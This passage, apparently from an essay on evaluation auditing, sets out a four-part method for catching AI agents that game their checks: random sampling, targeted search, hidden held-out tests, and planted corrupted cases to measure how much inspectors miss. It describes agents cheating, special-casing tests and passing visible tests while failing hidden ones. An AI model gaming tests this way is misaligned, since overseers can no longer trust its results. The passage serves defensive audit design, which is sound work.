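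Kapoor and colleagues tested the log reader by checking samples of 31 to 49 flagged runs by hand, and found that 87% to 100% of the flags were correct. This is reassuring about false alarms, but it doesn't measure detection power. Suppose 50 runs contain cheating and the reader flags ten runs, nine of them correctly. Its flags are 90% accurate, but it has missed 41 of the 50 cheating runs. Kapoor and colleagues did not measure the misses, because that would have meant reading many long, unflagged logs. The flags they checked were also about whether agents followed instructions and verified their work, not whether the agents cheated.

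*Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026), a survey of automated methods, still lists as open problems whether logs contain enough evidence and whether the conclusions people draw from them are valid.

### An audit in four parts

These audits and models suggest combining a random sample, a targeted search, checks that are new to the system, and a measurement of how much the inspectors miss. Suppose an auditor can inspect up to 500 checks by hand.

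**A random core.** The auditor spends 300 of the 500 on checks drawn at random from the full list. Every check needs some chance of selection, because cheating is safe on any check that can't be selected. *Information weighted sampling for detecting rare items in finite populations* (2013) makes the same point about security searches, where an inspector can give more weight to suspicious items but should not exempt any item that could be the one sought. If the core uses unequal chances, the auditor has to correct for them when estimating the overall rate.

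The party under audit must not control the draw or be able to repeat it. Karamuk and colleagues give the example of an auditor who inspects 100 items from a private test set of 1,000, ten of which are bad. The test set's owner escapes detection 35% of the time with one draw, but 88% of the time if it can secretly make five draws and show only the best. They propose that the owner first register a digital fingerprint of every item. A public source of random numbers, which nobody can predict or influence, then selects the sample. Any selected item the owner can't produce counts as a failure. The method can't show that the owner registered everything it should have, so someone still has to compare the list with the number of runs.

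The targeted part of the audit uses another 150 inspections to check where gaming would bring the most benefit or where something looks odd. Candidates include runs that barely passed, items that many replies satisfy with the same sentence, and agents that pass visible tests but fail hidden ones. Investigators were similarly led to Clase by a sportsbook's alert about one pitch. The auditor should report these findings separately, because adding them to the random core would recreate the problem with the 59.4% figure.

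Held-out checks are hidden tests that a program can run on every attempt at little cost, so the audit rate is 100% and the tests use none of the budget for human audits. If they catch 90% of special cases and the penalty is 100, the expected penalty is 90, which deters special-casing for any smaller gain. They work only while they stay hidden. If an auditor publishes a random tenth of the full set after each audit, about 41% of the tests will be public after five audits, so the owner has to keep writing new ones.

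The last 50 inspections measure detection power, the share of corrupted checks that inspectors recognise. The auditor mixes in 50 checks already known to be corrupted, so that inspectors can't tell which were planted. One source is ImpossibleBench, where every pass is a violation. If inspectors recognise 30 of the 50, their detection power is about 60%, give or take roughly 14 percentage points. Planted cases may be easier to spot than real ones, so the true figure could be lower.

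A single average can hide a lot. *Model-Assisted Probability of Detection Studies for Image-Based Human Inspection* (2026) models the chance that an inspector sees a flaw of size $x$ as

$$\Phi\left(\frac{x-m}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, $m$ is the size that the inspector would detect half the time, and $\sigma$ controls how quickly detection improves with size. The value of $m$ varies with the inspector and the particular flaw. If a flaw is one $\sigma$ above one inspector's $m$ and one $\sigma$ below another's, the first will see it 84% of the time and the second only 16%. An auditor of AI checks should likewise keep separate figures for each kind of gaming and each inspector, whether human or model.

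Two inspectors who examine the same checks can also provide an estimate without planted cases. Suppose one finds 40 corrupted checks, the other finds 30, and 20 are on both lists. The first inspector found 20 of the second's 30, which suggests a detection rate of about 67% and therefore a total of about 60 corrupted checks. Together they found 50, so about ten remain undetected. Gadrich and Katriel (2017), in *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection*, show that one can estimate both the defect rate and the two detection rates even without knowing which defects both inspectors found.

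The simple overlap calculation assumes that the inspectors make independent mistakes. Two language models often miss the same problems, which increases their overlap and makes both look better than they are, so it is safer to pair a model with a person.

A second reviewer has to confirm each flag before the auditor corrects the result of the random core for missed cases. If 1% of checks are corrupted, and inspectors recognise 60% of those but wrongly flag 2% of the sound ones, only about one flag in four will be right. If the reviewer confirms three cases among the 300 checks, the raw rate is 1%, but the best estimate at 60% detection power is 1.7%. If the reviewer confirms none, the auditor can rule out rates above about 1.7% with 95% confidence, assuming the detection power figure is correct.
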